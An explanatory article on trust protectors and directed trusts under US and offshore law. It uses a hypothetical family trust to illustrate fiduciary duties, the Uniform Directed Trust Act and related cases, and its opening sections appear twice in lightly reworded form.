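# Trust protectors and directed trusts as independent oversight of fiduciaries

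## Trustees and the outsiders appointed to check them

A trust protector is someone other than the trustee who holds powers of oversight over a trust, such as the power to dismiss the trustee or veto a payment. In a directed trust, the terms give someone who is not serving as trustee a power over part of how the trust is run. Protectors are common in trusts in offshore centres such as Bermuda and Jersey. Directed trusts are mostly an American arrangement and have their own statutes. Families and their lawyers use both largely because a trustee controls property for the benefit of other people, who are often badly placed to notice or stop careless or selfish management.

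### The trust and the trustee's duties

To create a trust, one person (the settlor) transfers property to another (the trustee), who must manage it for the benefit of a third person or group (the beneficiaries). The settlor sets the terms, normally in a written deed. As the UK tax authority explains in its manual page *Legal background to trusts & estates*, a trust is a relationship and not a legal person. Unlike a company, it therefore cannot own a house or sign a contract. The trustee does these things in its own name.

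In an invented example, Ruth Calder builds up a company that makes pumps. Late in life she puts $50 million into a trust: $35 million in shares of Calder Pumps, which no stock exchange lists, and $15 million in listed shares and bonds. The trustee is a trust company, a business that manages trusts for a fee. Ruth's two adult children receive the income for life, and when both have died the capital goes to her grandchildren. There are six grandchildren, aged 3 to 24, and more may be born. In the meantime the terms allow payments of capital to a grandchild for education, health or a first home. Ruth then dies.

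The trust company is a fiduciary. Its first duty is loyalty, which means it must use its powers for the beneficiaries and not for itself. It cannot buy the Calder shares for its own account, even at a fair price, unless the trust terms, the beneficiaries or a court allow it.

Prudence is the duty to manage trust property with the care and skill that a sensible person would use in managing someone else's property. For investments, that normally means spreading the risk. Holding 70 percent of a trust's value in one unlisted company is hard to reconcile with this duty, so a settlor who wants the family to keep its company has to provide for that in the trust's terms.

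The duty of impartiality exists because beneficiaries want different things from the same property. In *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, Sitkoff (2004) gives the classic example of a beneficiary who takes income for life and should prefer investments that pay well now, and another who takes the capital afterwards and should prefer growth. Ruth's children would like Calder Pumps to pay large dividends, while her grandchildren would do better if it built a new factory. The trustee may not simply side with the group that presses harder.

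A trustee must also use each power for its proper purpose, meaning the purpose for which the settlor gave it. Suppose the trust company pays the eldest grandchild $400,000 for a first home, on the private understanding that she will pass half to her husband, who is not a beneficiary. The payment is improper even though the trustee makes no profit from it.

### Why the ordinary checks are weak

These duties are strict on paper, but someone has to enforce them, and that is harder in a trust than in a company. Sitkoff borrows the economists' idea of agency costs, the losses that arise when one person manages for another and their interests differ. In a company these costs arise mainly between shareholders and managers. In a trust he finds two sources. The trustee may neglect the beneficiaries, and it may also depart from what the settlor wanted. Such a departure can suit everyone alive. Adult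 beneficiaries might offer to pay the trustee to hand over the capital early, against the settlor's instructions, and none of them would then complain.

In the Calder trust, the people with a right to complain include a three-year-old and children not yet born. A court can appoint a guardian to speak for them in litigation, but Sitkoff calls this a partial solution at best and says such guardians are often highly inflexible. Adults also have reasons not to sue. Suppose a careless investment loses $2 million, a lawsuit would cost $300,000, and eight beneficiaries share the loss equally. A beneficiary who sues alone would spend $300,000 to recover $250,000, while the other seven would recover their shares without paying anything. A court may order the trustee to pay her costs if she wins, but she has to risk the money first. She also has to know that the loss happened and that the trustee was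 at fault, which is harder to discover because the trustee keeps the accounts.

A beneficiary also cannot rely on a court to find the problem, because courts do not normally inspect trusts unless someone entitled to sue brings a case. Traditionally, the settlor could not sue, because courts treated the creation of a trust as a transfer of property after which she had no further legal interest. American settlors can keep the right to sue by keeping a benefit under the trust, but Sitkoff notes that this would probably bring unwelcome tax consequences. Ruth is dead, so she could not sue in any case. Market pressure is also weak. Nobody trades interests in a family trust, so a settlor cannot learn from a falling price that she has agreed to poor terms.

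Sitkoff explains how an outside overseer fills some of these gaps. The settlor gives a trusted friend who knows the family, often unpaid, the power to replace the trustee. She makes the friend a protector rather than a trustee because a protector need not know how to run a portfolio or keep trust accounts. The arrangement avoids the tax problem and continues after the settlor's death. If the protector can choose a successor, it may also outlast the friend, although the personal connection weakens with each succession.

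One objection to protectors is that someone should watch them too. Sitkoff accepts this but judges that the savings probably exceed the new costs. That seems right to us where the beneficiaries are young or scattered, but his judgment rests on theory. He acknowledges that good data on trusts in practice are hard to obtain. The closest data he offers come from studies of companies that shield their boards from takeover, which he uses to support making trustees easier to remove.

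## Trustees and the outsiders appointed to check them

A trust protector is someone other than the trustee who has powers to oversee a trust, such as dismissing the trustee or refusing consent to a payment. The terms of a directed trust give someone who is not serving as trustee power over part of how the trust is run. Trusts in offshore centres such as Bermuda and Jersey commonly have protectors, while directed trusts are mostly American and have their own statutes. Families and their lawyers use both for much the same reason. A trustee controls property for the benefit of other people, who are often badly placed to notice or stop careless or selfish management.

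### The trust and the trustee's duties

To create a trust, one person (the settlor) transfers property to another (the trustee), who must manage it for the benefit of a third person or group (the beneficiaries). The settlor sets the terms, normally in a written deed. A trust is a relationship, not a legal person, according to the UK tax authority's manual page *Legal background to trusts & estates*. So a trust, unlike a company, cannot own a house or sign a contract, and the trustee does both in its own name.

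In a hypothetical case, Ruth Calder builds up a pump manufacturer, Calder Pumps. Late in life she puts $50 million into a trust, made up of $35 million in unlisted Calder Pumps shares and $15 million in listed shares and bonds. The trustee is a trust company, a business that manages trusts for a fee. Ruth's two adult children receive the income for life, and when both have died the capital goes to her grandchildren. Until then, the terms allow payments of capital to a grandchild for education, health or a first home. Ruth has six grandchildren, aged 3 to 24, and more may be born. She then dies.

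The trust company is a fiduciary, and its first duty is loyalty. It must use its powers for the beneficiaries, not for itself. It cannot buy the Calder shares for its own account, even at a fair price, unless the trust terms, the beneficiaries or a court allow it.

Prudence is the duty to manage a trust with the care and skill that a sensible person would bring to someone else's property. For investments, that normally means spreading the risk. Holding 70 percent of a trust's value in one unlisted company is hard to reconcile with this duty, so a settlor who wants the family to keep its company has to provide for that in the trust's terms.

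The duty of impartiality exists because beneficiaries want different things from the same property. Sitkoff (2004) gives the classic case in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, where a beneficiary who takes income for life should prefer investments that pay well now, and one who takes the capital afterwards should prefer growth. Ruth's children would like Calder Pumps to pay large dividends, and her grandchildren would do better if it built a new factory. The trustee may not side with one group just because it contacts the trustee more often.

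A trustee must also use each power for its proper purpose, meaning the purpose for which the settlor gave it. Suppose the trust company pays the eldest grandchild $400,000 for a first home, on the private understanding that she will pass half to her husband, who is not a beneficiary. The payment is improper even though the trustee makes no profit from it.

### Why the ordinary checks are weak

These duties are harder to enforce in trusts than in companies. Sitkoff borrows the economists' idea of agency costs, the losses that arise when one person manages for another and their interests differ. In a company, these costs arise mainly between shareholders and managers. In a trust, he finds two main sources, because the trustee may neglect the beneficiaries and may also depart from what the settlor wanted. A departure from the settlor's wishes can suit everyone still alive. For example, adult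 beneficiaries might offer to pay the trustee to hand over the capital early, against the settlor's instructions, and none of them would then complain.

In the Calder trust, the people with a right to complain include a three-year-old and children not yet born. A court can appoint a guardian to speak for them in litigation, but Sitkoff calls this a partial solution at best and describes such guardians as often highly inflexible. The adults have their own reasons not to sue. If a careless investment loses $2 million and eight beneficiaries share the loss equally, each loses $250,000. A beneficiary who sues alone at a cost of $300,000 spends more than her share of the recovery, while the other seven receive theirs without paying. A court may order the trustee to pay her costs if she wins, but she has to risk the money first. She also has to know that the loss happened and that the trustee was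 at fault, which can be hard to discover because the trustee keeps the accounts.

Courts normally review a trust only when someone entitled to sue brings a case. Traditionally the settlor could not sue, because courts treated the creation of a trust as a transfer of property that left her with no legal interest in it. American settlors can keep the right to sue by keeping a benefit under the trust, but Sitkoff notes that this would probably bring unwelcome tax consequences. Ruth is dead in any case, so she cannot sue. Market pressure is also weak. Nobody trades interests in a family trust, so a settlor cannot learn from a falling price that she has agreed to poor terms.

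An outside overseer fills some of these gaps. In Sitkoff's account, the settlor names a trusted friend, often unpaid, as protector, with the power to replace the trustee. She does not make the friend trustee because the friend may not know how to run a portfolio or keep trust accounts, which a protector need not do. The arrangement avoids the tax problem and continues after the settlor's death. If the protector can choose a successor, it may also outlast the friend, although the personal connection weakens with each succession.

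One objection to protectors is that they need watching too. Sitkoff accepts this but judges that the savings probably exceed the new costs. That is plausible where the beneficiaries are young or scattered, but it rests on theory. He acknowledges that good data on trusts in practice are hard to obtain. The nearest numbers he offers come from studies of companies that shield their boards from takeover, and he uses them to support making trustees easier to remove.

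### Where the outsiders came from

The practice of giving outsiders powers over a trust is older than the title of protector. Nolan points out in *Trustees and Third Party Powers* that settlors have for centuries given people other than trustees a power of appointment, which is a power to choose who within a class of beneficiaries receives the property. For example, a husband might leave his estate on trust and let his widow decide which of the children received what. Some British trusts went further and let non-trustees direct or control the trustees. *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (Briggs and Richards, 2026) cites a 1949 tax case about the Vestey family as an example. Briggs and Richards are judges of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda, and their decision settled how far a protector may refuse consent where the trust deed is silent.

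Offshore trusts made such powers routine. Briggs and Richards report a consensus among practitioners that protectors have been common there since the mid to late 1980s. They attribute this to distance, because a settlor who makes a trust at home can appoint a relative, friend or family adviser as trustee, while one who sets it up in Bermuda has to take a local trust company that rarely knows the family. According to Nolan, settlors usually go offshore for tax reasons, and sometimes to escape forced heirship, the rule in some countries that reserves part of an estate for close relatives. He explains that settlors seldom keep the powers themselves because tax rules in the United Kingdom and elsewhere treat the trust's income and gains as the settlor's own if he retains control, and because a court at home may compel a bankrupt settlor to use his powers in a particular way.

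The trusts in the Privy Council case show the change happening in one family, whose name the court keeps secret. Mr X and his relatives began creating the trusts in the 1950s. In 1989 and 1990 Bermudian companies replaced the English trustees of many of them. In the early to mid-1990s, under a scheme called Operation Protector, the trustees added a standard set of clauses to nearly all the existing trusts. Under those clauses:

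- The trustees need the protector's prior written consent to pay out capital, and to sell or vote shares in the family's main company.
- The protector can remove and replace trustees in an emergency, and decides in its own discretion whether an emergency exists.
- If the office of protector falls vacant, the consent requirements lapse until someone fills it.
- If there are several protectors and they disagree, the trustees may go ahead after consulting each of them.

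The parties agreed, on expert evidence, that the consent wording was standard and in common use in the mid-1990s, so the case is a fair guide to ordinary drafting at the time. The usual explanation fits these protectors less well, because they were two companies incorporated in Jersey, and whether they were closer to the family than the trustees in Bermuda depended on who ran them.

American lawyers had meanwhile been discussing a similar figure, the "trust adviser". *Trust protectors under current Florida law* cites the law professor Lawrence Frolik, who pointed to a 1965 Harvard Law Review article on the subject. Delaware passed a directed-trust statute in 1986, and South Dakota, Alaska and Nevada also enacted such laws. O'Brien, in *Law Firms as Trust Directors*, connects the demand for these laws with the rise of the corporate trustee. Managing investments came to require research that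 a local, personal trustee could not do, and large, impersonal companies took over the work. Settlors then wanted someone who knew the family to have a say. By 2004 Sitkoff was describing the protector as having moved from offshore asset-protection trusts into ordinary ones.

Trustees had their own reasons to welcome the statutes. A trustee has long been able to delegate investment to a professional manager, but it must choose and supervise the manager prudently, and it is liable if it does either badly. It generally cannot delegate discretionary decisions about payments to beneficiaries. If the settlor names an investment or distribution director in the deed, the director holds the decision from the start, and much of the trustee's liability may pass to the director. O'Brien expects trust companies to save on liability insurance and suggests that this may justify lower fees. A protector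 with a consent power adds a check on the trustee's decision, whereas a director with a power to instruct takes the decision away from the trustee, which can leave fewer people checking it than before.

The law was slow to settle who is responsible for what in a directed trust. In *Making Directed Trusts Work*, Morley and Sitkoff (2018) found the common law uncertain and the existing statutes "in disarray". They were hardly neutral about the need for reform, since both had led the drafting of the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a 2017 model statute that 20 jurisdictions had enacted by October 2025. But they are right that the difficulty arose because trust law developed over centuries on the assumption that the trustee held all the power to run the trust.

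### The usual powers

Titles are a poor guide to what an overseer can do. Briggs and Richards stress that "protector" is not a term of art, and that the law has so far attached no particular duties or rights to the office. The Uniform Act calls the non-trustee a trust director, whatever title the deed uses. South Dakota's statute has "trust protectors" and "trust advisors", and divides the advisors by whether they deal with investments or distributions. One has to read the powers in the deed. These are the common ones:

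| Power | What the holder may do | What is left to the trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Dismiss the trustee and usually name a successor | Hand over the property and records |
| Consent | Approve or refuse a step the trustee proposes, such as a payment of capital | Make the proposal, and wait for approval |
| Direct | Instruct the trustee to buy, sell, vote or pay | Carry out a valid instruction |
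| Amend | Change the terms, for example after a change in tax law | Run the trust on the new terms |
| Change governing law | Put the trust under another jurisdiction's law | Adapt to the new law, or make way for a trustee there |
| Control information | Decide what beneficiaries may learn about the trust | Keep the accounts, and release what the terms and the law allow |

Some protectors can also add or exclude beneficiaries. Lawyers often call a consent power a veto, but Nolan separates the two. With a consent power, the trustee cannot act until the overseer agrees. With a veto, as he uses the term, the trustee acts first and the act stands until the overseer strikes it down. The overseer may never hear that the trustee has sold a building, for example, or may find the sale impossible to unwind. Nolan thinks this is why drafters mostly prefer consent powers.

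A settlor can divide these powers among as many people as she likes. O'Brien reproduces an example in which a trust company is trustee, an investment adviser manages the listed securities, an aunt decides on payments to descendants, a brother votes the shares in the family company, a sister manages the real estate, and an uncle can replace the trustee and choose successors to the advisers. Each can receive a separate fee, and they are not all held to the same standard of care.

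Ruth Calder's deed is simpler, with four offices. The trust company holds legal title to the trust's assets, keeps the accounts and files the tax returns. The investment director, formerly finance chief of Calder Pumps and still a member of its board, tells the trustee what to buy and sell and how to vote the company's shares. The distribution director, an old friend of Ruth's, decides on payments of capital to the grandchildren. The independent protector is a retired lawyer who has no family or business tie to the Calders and receives nothing from the trust except a fee. The protector can remove and replace the trustee and either director, must consent before anyone sells shares in Calder Pumps, and can amend the administrative terms.

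If the eldest grandchild now asks for $400,000 towards a home, the distribution director decides whether to grant the request. If it is granted, the investment director chooses which of the listed securities to sell, and the trust company sells them, pays her and records the payment. The protector is involved only if the investment director would rather sell Calder shares, which requires the protector's consent.

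## How a directed trust splits investment, distribution and administration

In the Calder trust, three people can give the trust company orders or withhold permission from it, and the company has to know which orders and refusals bind it. The Uniform Act's rules on this apply when a trust's main place of administration is in a state that has enacted the Act. The Calder trust is assumed to be in such a state. The rules also cover trusts created before the state's law took effect, but only for decisions made after that date.

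### What counts as a power of direction

Section 2 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017) defines a power of direction as a "power over a trust" that the terms grant to someone who is not then serving as trustee. Morley and Sitkoff say that the drafting committee chose this phrase carefully after reviewing every existing state statute, along with sample clauses from trust lawyers and bankers, because it wanted wording broad enough to cover them all. The phrase covers powers to choose investments, vote shares, value assets, set the trustee's pay, amend the terms, decide whether a beneficiary is mentally capable, and release a trustee from liability for a past mistake.

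The holder may instruct the trustee, as Ruth's investment director does. A deed may instead let the holder act alone, for example by signing the contract to invest in a private fund, or require the trustee to get the holder's approval first. A holder is a trust director only while not serving as trustee, so a trustee who retires but keeps the power to choose investments becomes a trust director on retiring.

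### Powers that the Act leaves out

Read literally, the definition would cover many arrangements that have nothing to do with directed trusts. A settlor who can cancel her trust and take the property back has a power over a trust, and so does a widow who may choose in her will which of the children inherits. The drafters did not want to turn these people into trust directors, so section 5 excludes five kinds of power:

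- A power of appointment such as the widow's, if she does not hold it as a fiduciary. She may choose as arbitrarily as she likes within the class that the settlor allowed.
- A power to appoint or remove a trustee or trust director. Clauses of this kind were already common for other reasons, and the drafters left them to other law.
- A settlor's power over a trust that she can still revoke. The trustee of a revocable trust owes its duties to her and not to the beneficiaries.
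- A beneficiary's power, so far as it affects only her own interest or that of another beneficiary whom she legally represents.
- A power that has to be nonfiduciary for the settlor's federal tax plan to work, if the terms make it so. The usual example is a power to swap trust assets for others of equal value, which planners include so that the settlor pays the tax on the trust's income.

The exclusion for beneficiaries does not extend to powers over other people's interests. In *Vena v. Vena* (2008), an Illinois appeal court refused to enforce a clause that let a majority of the beneficiaries release the trustee from liability to all of them, because the minority had no remedy against the majority. Morley and Sitkoff explain that the result would be the opposite under the Act, because the majority would be trust directors and the minority could sue them for an abusive release.

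Two of these exclusions matter in the Calder trust. The protector, a retired lawyer, is a trust director when deciding whether to consent to a sale of Calder shares or when amending the administrative terms, but not when dismissing the trust company.

Whether the distribution director is a fiduciary depends on how Ruth's lawyer drafted the deed. Under section 5(c), a non-trustee's power to choose who receives trust property counts as a power of appointment unless the terms provide otherwise. If the deed said only that Ruth's friend "may pay capital to any of my grandchildren", the friend could favor one grandchild out of affection, and the Act would not apply to the power. The list of purposes in Ruth's deed (education, health or a first home) may suggest a fiduciary role, but her lawyer would do better to state it outright, and this example assumes that he did. The Act's drafters left settlors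 free to grant nonfiduciary powers over distribution because they thought history had settled that settlors could do so, and they added the presumption for deeds that leave the kind of power unclear. The presumption is easy to miss because a reader who knows that trust directors are fiduciaries would expect the opposite.

### Finding the power in the terms

Section 6(a) of the Act allows the terms of a trust to grant a power of direction. A director has only the powers those terms grant, plus some incidental ones, so the trust company has to start with the terms. These can extend beyond the deed to include other evidence of the settlor's intentions that a court would admit, and later changes made by a court or by a trustee or director with authority to make them. If Ruth's protector amended the administrative terms last year, a trust officer who reads only the original deed may follow a direction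 that is no longer valid.

Some states instead list ready-made powers in their statutes. Morley and Sitkoff illustrate the drawback with South Dakota. Suppose a deed asks an accountant to value a trust's unlisted shares and gives her no other task. The South Dakota statute makes her an "investment trust advisor", who by default can order the trustee to buy and sell. A settlor can remove the unwanted powers, but only if her lawyer notices them. The argument for ready-made lists is that they save drafting. Morley and Sitkoff reply that a lawyer has to tailor the list anyway, which seems right. Under their own approach, though, a lawyer who forgets a power leaves a gap.

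Under section 6(b)(1), unless the terms provide otherwise, a director may use "any further power appropriate to" a power that the terms grant. Whether a further power is appropriate depends on why the settlor granted the original power and on the job the director is doing. According to the drafters' official comments, which the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Maine Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2019) reprints, a director may be able, for example, to incur reasonable costs at the trust's expense, report to beneficiaries, hire a professional adviser, or go to court.

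The power to go to court addresses a problem from *Schwartz v. Wellin* (2014), in which a federal court in South Carolina held that a trust protector had no standing to sue. Under the Act, a director whose trustee ignored a valid order could normally sue. Section 6(b) also makes majority decision the default for directors who share a power. The drafters assumed that a court could break a deadlock, as it can among trustees.

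### An order to buy shares

The Act does not prescribe a form for directions, but Ruth's deed requires a signed, written order that identifies the asset and the amount. The investment director sends the trust company such an order to buy 20,000 shares in a listed water company, then trading at $30, and to sell government bonds to raise the $600,000.

Under section 9(a), the trust company must "take reasonable action to comply". It must first take reasonable care to establish that the order is within the director's power. Here the deed lets him choose investments, and the order is in writing and signed. The trust company must then buy the shares within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, and avoid conflicts of interest. For example, it could not fill the order from a block of the same shares that it wanted to get rid of.

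The trust company does not have to judge whether the water company is a good investment or whether the trust already holds too many utilities. If it buys promptly and the price then halves, the trust loses $300,000, but the trust company is not liable for following the order unless doing so amounted to willful misconduct on its own part. If it instead takes three weeks to act on the order and the price rises to $33 in the meantime, the trust pays $60,000 more than it needed to, and the trust company is liable because the delay was its own failure.

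Morley and Sitkoff point out that Delaware's older statute, read literally, excuses a directed trustee from everything short of willful misconduct, so it would excuse a careless delay in carrying out a direction. They also found no express duty in the statute to follow directions at all. A court might well find a duty to follow directions, and to do so carefully, in the general law of trusts.

The trust company must refuse an order outside the investment director's power, because a trustee's basic duty is to follow the terms of the trust. It would have to refuse, for example, if the director told it to pay $50,000 to a grandchild or to sell Calder shares without the protector's consent.

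### An order to pay a grandchild

Ruth's friend, the distribution director, has a power that arises only when a grandchild asks for money. The drafters had such clauses in mind. Someone with this kind of power does not have to monitor the trust between requests, which makes the job easier for an unpaid friend to accept.

The eldest grandchild asks for the $400,000 towards a first home. The friend agrees, and because the seller wants the money by Friday, she telephones the trust company and tells it to pay. The deed requires distribution orders to be in writing too. Morley and Sitkoff use an oral order as their example of a direction that does not bind the trustee, because a director who ignores the required form is not using the power the settlor gave her.

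The trust company must therefore not pay yet. If it did, and the friend later said she had agreed to $40,000, it would have paid without authority. Section 9(a) would offer little protection, because it covers a trustee that complies with an exercise of the director's power, and the telephone call was not one. The trust company should ask the friend at once for a signed order. If the sale falls through in the meantime, it has a good defense to any complaint.

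When the signed order arrives, the trust company checks that the payee is one of Ruth's grandchildren and that the purpose is one the deed allows. It does not consider whether $400,000 is too generous when there are five other grandchildren to provide for, since the deed leaves that decision to the friend.

The scope of the friend's power is harder to separate from the wisdom of her decision here than with the water company shares. If the grandchild plans to rent out the apartment for two years before moving in, the trust company cannot simply leave it to the friend to decide whether it is a "first home", because that question concerns the limits of her power. A directed trustee with reasonable doubt about its duty may ask a court for instructions under section 9(d), but that takes time and money while the seller is waiting.

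A settlor can avoid the problem through the deed. The drafters' list of possible powers includes a power to determine whether an event affecting the trust has happened, and a similar clause could let the friend decide what counts as a first home. The trust company would then have less to check, but one fewer person could stop an improper payment.

### What stays with the trust company

Administration is mostly what remains once the settlor has given investment and distribution to others. The trust company must look after the title, accounts and tax returns, keep the assets safe and report to the beneficiaries, all under a trustee's ordinary duties.

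The Uniform Directed Trust Act defines a directed trustee as a trustee that is subject to a power of direction, without limiting the label to the matters the power covers. In the Colorado Bar Association's *Proposed Additions to Conforming Changes for UDTA* (2018), a subcommittee asked whether a trustee whose director could order only the sale of one company's stock would also be a directed trustee for all other matters. It considered adding "to the extent of the power" to the definition but recommended the uniform wording.

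Section 9 of the Act seems to answer the question, because it relieves a trustee only for complying with a director's exercise or non-exercise of a power. A trust company that files a tax return late was not complying with anyone's direction, so it cannot use the investment director's existence as a defense.

The drafters made the same distinction for decisions that a trustee shares with other people. Suppose a deed asks a committee of the trustee and the beneficiary's son to decide whether the beneficiary is still mentally capable. The trustee has its full duties when it votes, and the reduced duties of a directed trustee when it carries out the committee's decision. Similarly, a trustee that needs a director's approval must use ordinary prudence in deciding what to propose, but if the director refuses, the trustee is liable for accepting the refusal only if doing so is willful misconduct.

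### Direction and delegation

A trustee can also delegate investment to an outside specialist without the settlor's involvement. This can look identical to a directed trust, with a specialist choosing the investments and a trust company holding them, but a delegate's authority comes from the trustee, while a trust director's comes from the settlor.

| | Delegation | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the specialist | The trustee | The settlor, by name or by a procedure in the terms |
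| What the trustee does | Selects, instructs and monitors the specialist with reasonable care | Checks the scope and form of each order, and executes it properly |
| What the trustee answers for | Poor selection, instructions or monitoring | Obeying an order outside the power, poor execution, or its own willful misconduct |

If Ruth had appointed no investment director, the trust company might have hired a manager for the $15 million of listed securities, and that manager might have put $5 million into one speculative stock and lost $2 million. The beneficiaries could claim against the trust company for careless instructions and monitoring if it had set no limit on the size of a single holding and never opened the quarterly reports. If it had chosen the manager carefully, set sensible limits and read the reports, it would not be liable for what the manager did.

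If the investment director had ordered the same purchase in proper form, the trust company would normally owe nothing, no matter how little it had monitored the portfolio. The beneficiaries would have to seek compensation from the director, a retired finance chief who may not have $2 million.

Direction and delegation can also be combined. A trust director may be able to delegate, and the official comments in the Maine Legislature's bill give the director the same duties of selection, instruction and monitoring as a trustee who delegates. A deed can also let a director tell the trustee which manager to hire, so that the trustee signs a contract with a manager it did not choose. The Act has no specific rule on who must supervise that manager. The director who ordered the appointment is the natural candidate, but a careful drafter would settle the point in the deed.

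### Splitting powers among co-trustees

A settlor can also divide the work by appointing several trustees. This does not create a directed trust, because a serving trustee cannot be a trust director, even if the terms let her overrule the other trustees. The main practical difference is that co-trustees hold title to the trust property together, whereas a trust director holds none, which can matter to banks, buyers and tax authorities.

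The older law treated co-trustees as a check on one another. Each had to take part in running the trust, use reasonable care to prevent a breach by another, and seek redress if one occurred. A Scottish judge acknowledged in 1897 that it was "disagreeable to take a cotrustee by the throat", but held that a trustee may not avoid such conflict at the expense of the trust. Limiting a co-trustee's role did not remove the duty. A co-trustee who had no say over investments but knew that a colleague was stealing still had to take reasonable steps to stop it.

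Section 12 keeps these rules as the default but lets the settlor relieve a co-trustee of responsibility for another co-trustee's decisions to the same extent as a directed trustee. Suppose Ruth had made her daughter a co-trustee with sole control of the Calder shares, and the deed relieved the trust company of responsibility for them. Under the older law, the trust company would still have had to take reasonable steps if it found the daughter selling shares to herself at a low price. Under section 12, it would be liable only for its own willful misconduct.

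The drafters reasoned that Ruth could have had the same result by calling her daughter a trust director, so they saw little point in refusing it because of a label. Morley and Sitkoff add that the deed need not mention the section, as long as it shows the intention. A settlor might therefore lose the protection without fully realizing it. Lawyers often include a clause giving one trustee control of the family business and excusing the others from liability for it. Someone who appoints two trustees so that each will watch the other should have her lawyer check for such a clause, because in a state that has adopted the Act, the clause may remove most of the duty to watch.

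## The duties of protectors, directors and directed trustees

A directed trustee can carry out an investment order without judging it, so the beneficiaries' protection depends on what duties the person giving the order owes them and how bad an order must be before the trustee is liable for obeying it. State laws differ on both points, and some combinations of rules leave beneficiaries with hardly anyone to sue.

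### The director as a kind of trustee

Under Section 8 of the Uniform Act, a trust director has the same duties as a trustee "in a like position and under similar circumstances", and the same liability for breaching them. A director who holds a power alone has the duties of a sole trustee, and one who shares it has those of a co-trustee. Ruth's investment director decides alone, so when he chooses investments he owes her children and grandchildren the loyalty, prudence and impartiality of a sole trustee. He has no duties concerning the tax returns because he has no power over them.

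According to Morley and Sitkoff, most older statutes called the trust director a fiduciary without specifying what kind. Company directors are fiduciaries too, but courts hold them to a less strict standard than trustees and rarely second-guess an honest, informed business decision that turns out badly. Comparing the trust director to a trustee settles which body of law applies and brings in each state's own variations. For example, if a state lets the terms of a trust cancel the trustee's duty to give beneficiaries information, the terms can cancel the trust director's duty too.

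A settlor can reduce a director's duties as far as she could reduce a trustee's, but no further. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model trust statute from 2000, no clause can excuse a trustee who acts in bad faith or with reckless indifference to the beneficiaries, and many states have adopted this limit. O'Brien reproduces a trust that divides powers among many people, and one clause makes the aunt who decides on payments liable only for willful misconduct. If she approved every request without reading it, a court applying the Code's limit could find her reckless and hold her liable despite the clause.

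The Act makes an exception for health professionals. If a deed allows payments to a beneficiary only while a doctor certifies that he is sober, the doctor has a power over the trust and is therefore a trust director. Section 8(b) frees her from duty and liability under the Act unless the terms of the trust provide otherwise, though the rules of medical ethics still bind her. The drafters expected doctors to refuse the task if it made them fiduciaries.

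### Where states disagree

The drafters surveyed the existing statutes and found that the great majority treated a trust director as a fiduciary of some kind. States differ mainly on whether a settlor can opt out of this rule and whether it covers protectors whose powers do not resemble a trustee's.

| Rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| The director is a fiduciary, and the deed cannot remove the duty altogether | Michigan, New Hampshire |
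| The director is a fiduciary unless the deed provides otherwise | Delaware, and Nevada for investment advisers |
| A director of investments is a fiduciary, but a protector is not unless the deed provides otherwise | South Dakota, Alaska, Arizona |
| The position is unclear | New Jersey, for powers other than investment |

In New Hampshire, a protector must act in good faith and in accordance with the trust's terms and purposes and the beneficiaries' interests, even if the deed gives her "absolute" or "sole" discretion. New Jersey's position is unclear. Its legislature adapted a model provision that presumed directors to be fiduciaries, deleting the presumption but keeping a rule about what trustees should do when a director breaches a fiduciary duty. In *Who's the Boss?*, Ferges, Dibble and colleagues found no reported New Jersey decision that resolves the contradiction.

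Under the South Dakota statute, as set out in *Directed Trusts* (Nenno, 2020), a protector acts as a fiduciary only if the deed makes her one or she is using the authority of an investment or distribution advisor. A protector who orders a sale of shares therefore has fiduciary duties, but one who uses a power in the deed to halve a grandchild's share has none unless the deed says otherwise. The grandchild might still rely on the statute's description elsewhere of protectors as using their powers "in the best interests of the trust", but this argument is uncertain because the same sentence gives protectors "sole and absolute discretion".

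### Whether protectors should owe duties

Morley and Sitkoff argue that directors should be fiduciaries because the person who holds a power is in the best position to bear responsibility for it. One reason for exempting protectors from fiduciary duties is that many of their powers were never part of a trustee's job. Ferges and colleagues distinguish a "power of direction", such as choosing investments, from a "power of protection", such as changing the terms or moving the trust to another state. Some legislatures seem to have reasoned that people who don't do a trustee's work should not have a trustee's duties.

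That distinction is a poor guide to how much harm a protector can do. A protector who removes a grandchild from the trust harms him more than an investment director who buys a bad stock. Nenno, a lawyer at a Delaware trust company, thinks protectors should usually be fiduciaries, except when they hold powers such as the tax-planning power to swap trust assets.

Stewart Sterk's 2006 article *Trust Protectors, Agency Costs, and Fiduciary Duty* connects the question with agency costs. On this approach, a duty is worth imposing if it prevents more loss than it causes. Without a duty, Ruth's protector could accept a consulting contract from the trust company and then decline to dismiss the company. The grandchildren could not easily detect this, for the same reasons they could not easily detect misconduct by the trust company. But a duty can also cause losses. A careful lawyer would charge for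 the risk of being sued, and might dismiss a competent trustee to protect herself from criticism. An unpaid friend might refuse to serve at all.

These costs come mostly from the duty of care, because a friend who worries about making an honest mistake has little to fear from a rule against taking bribes. We therefore find a much stronger case for a duty of loyalty than for holding an unpaid protector to a professional's standard of care. The Uniform Act allows a deed to excuse a director's ordinary carelessness and to limit her to a power that arises only on request.

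### What the courts have decided

In *McLean v. Davis* (2009), a Missouri appeal court considered the duties of a protector who could replace the trustee. A state statute presumed he was a fiduciary, and the deed provided that he acted as one. The court nevertheless found questions of fact about the extent of those duties. When the case returned in 2013, the appeal court held that he had no duty to monitor the trustee in order to decide whether to replace it.

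A protector can therefore be a fiduciary when he uses a power but have no duty to look for reasons to use it. If Ruth wants her protector to read the trust company's accounts every year, the deed should require it. The Uniform Act would not impose that duty, because it leaves the power to remove a trustee to other law.

In *Mount* (2017), Delaware's Court of Chancery considered Ronald Mount's trust deed, which provided that the protector "shall serve in a non-fiduciary capacity". The court enforced the clause and dismissed the complaint against the protector. It relied on the statute that permits such clauses and on Delaware's policy of letting settlors dispose of their property as freely as possible.

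A protector who is not a fiduciary must still use her powers for the purposes the settlor allowed. The law has long imposed this limit on people who hold powers without being fiduciaries. For example, a widow who may choose which of her children inherits cannot pick one on the understanding that he will hand half the money to her new husband. A Bermuda court ruled in 2013 that a protector is likewise constrained even if the deed declares the office non-fiduciary. A beneficiary who relies on this limit has a harder case than one who can allege disloyalty, because she has to show that the protector went outside the purpose of the power, not merely that the protector was careless or unfair.

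### An order to sell to the director's wife

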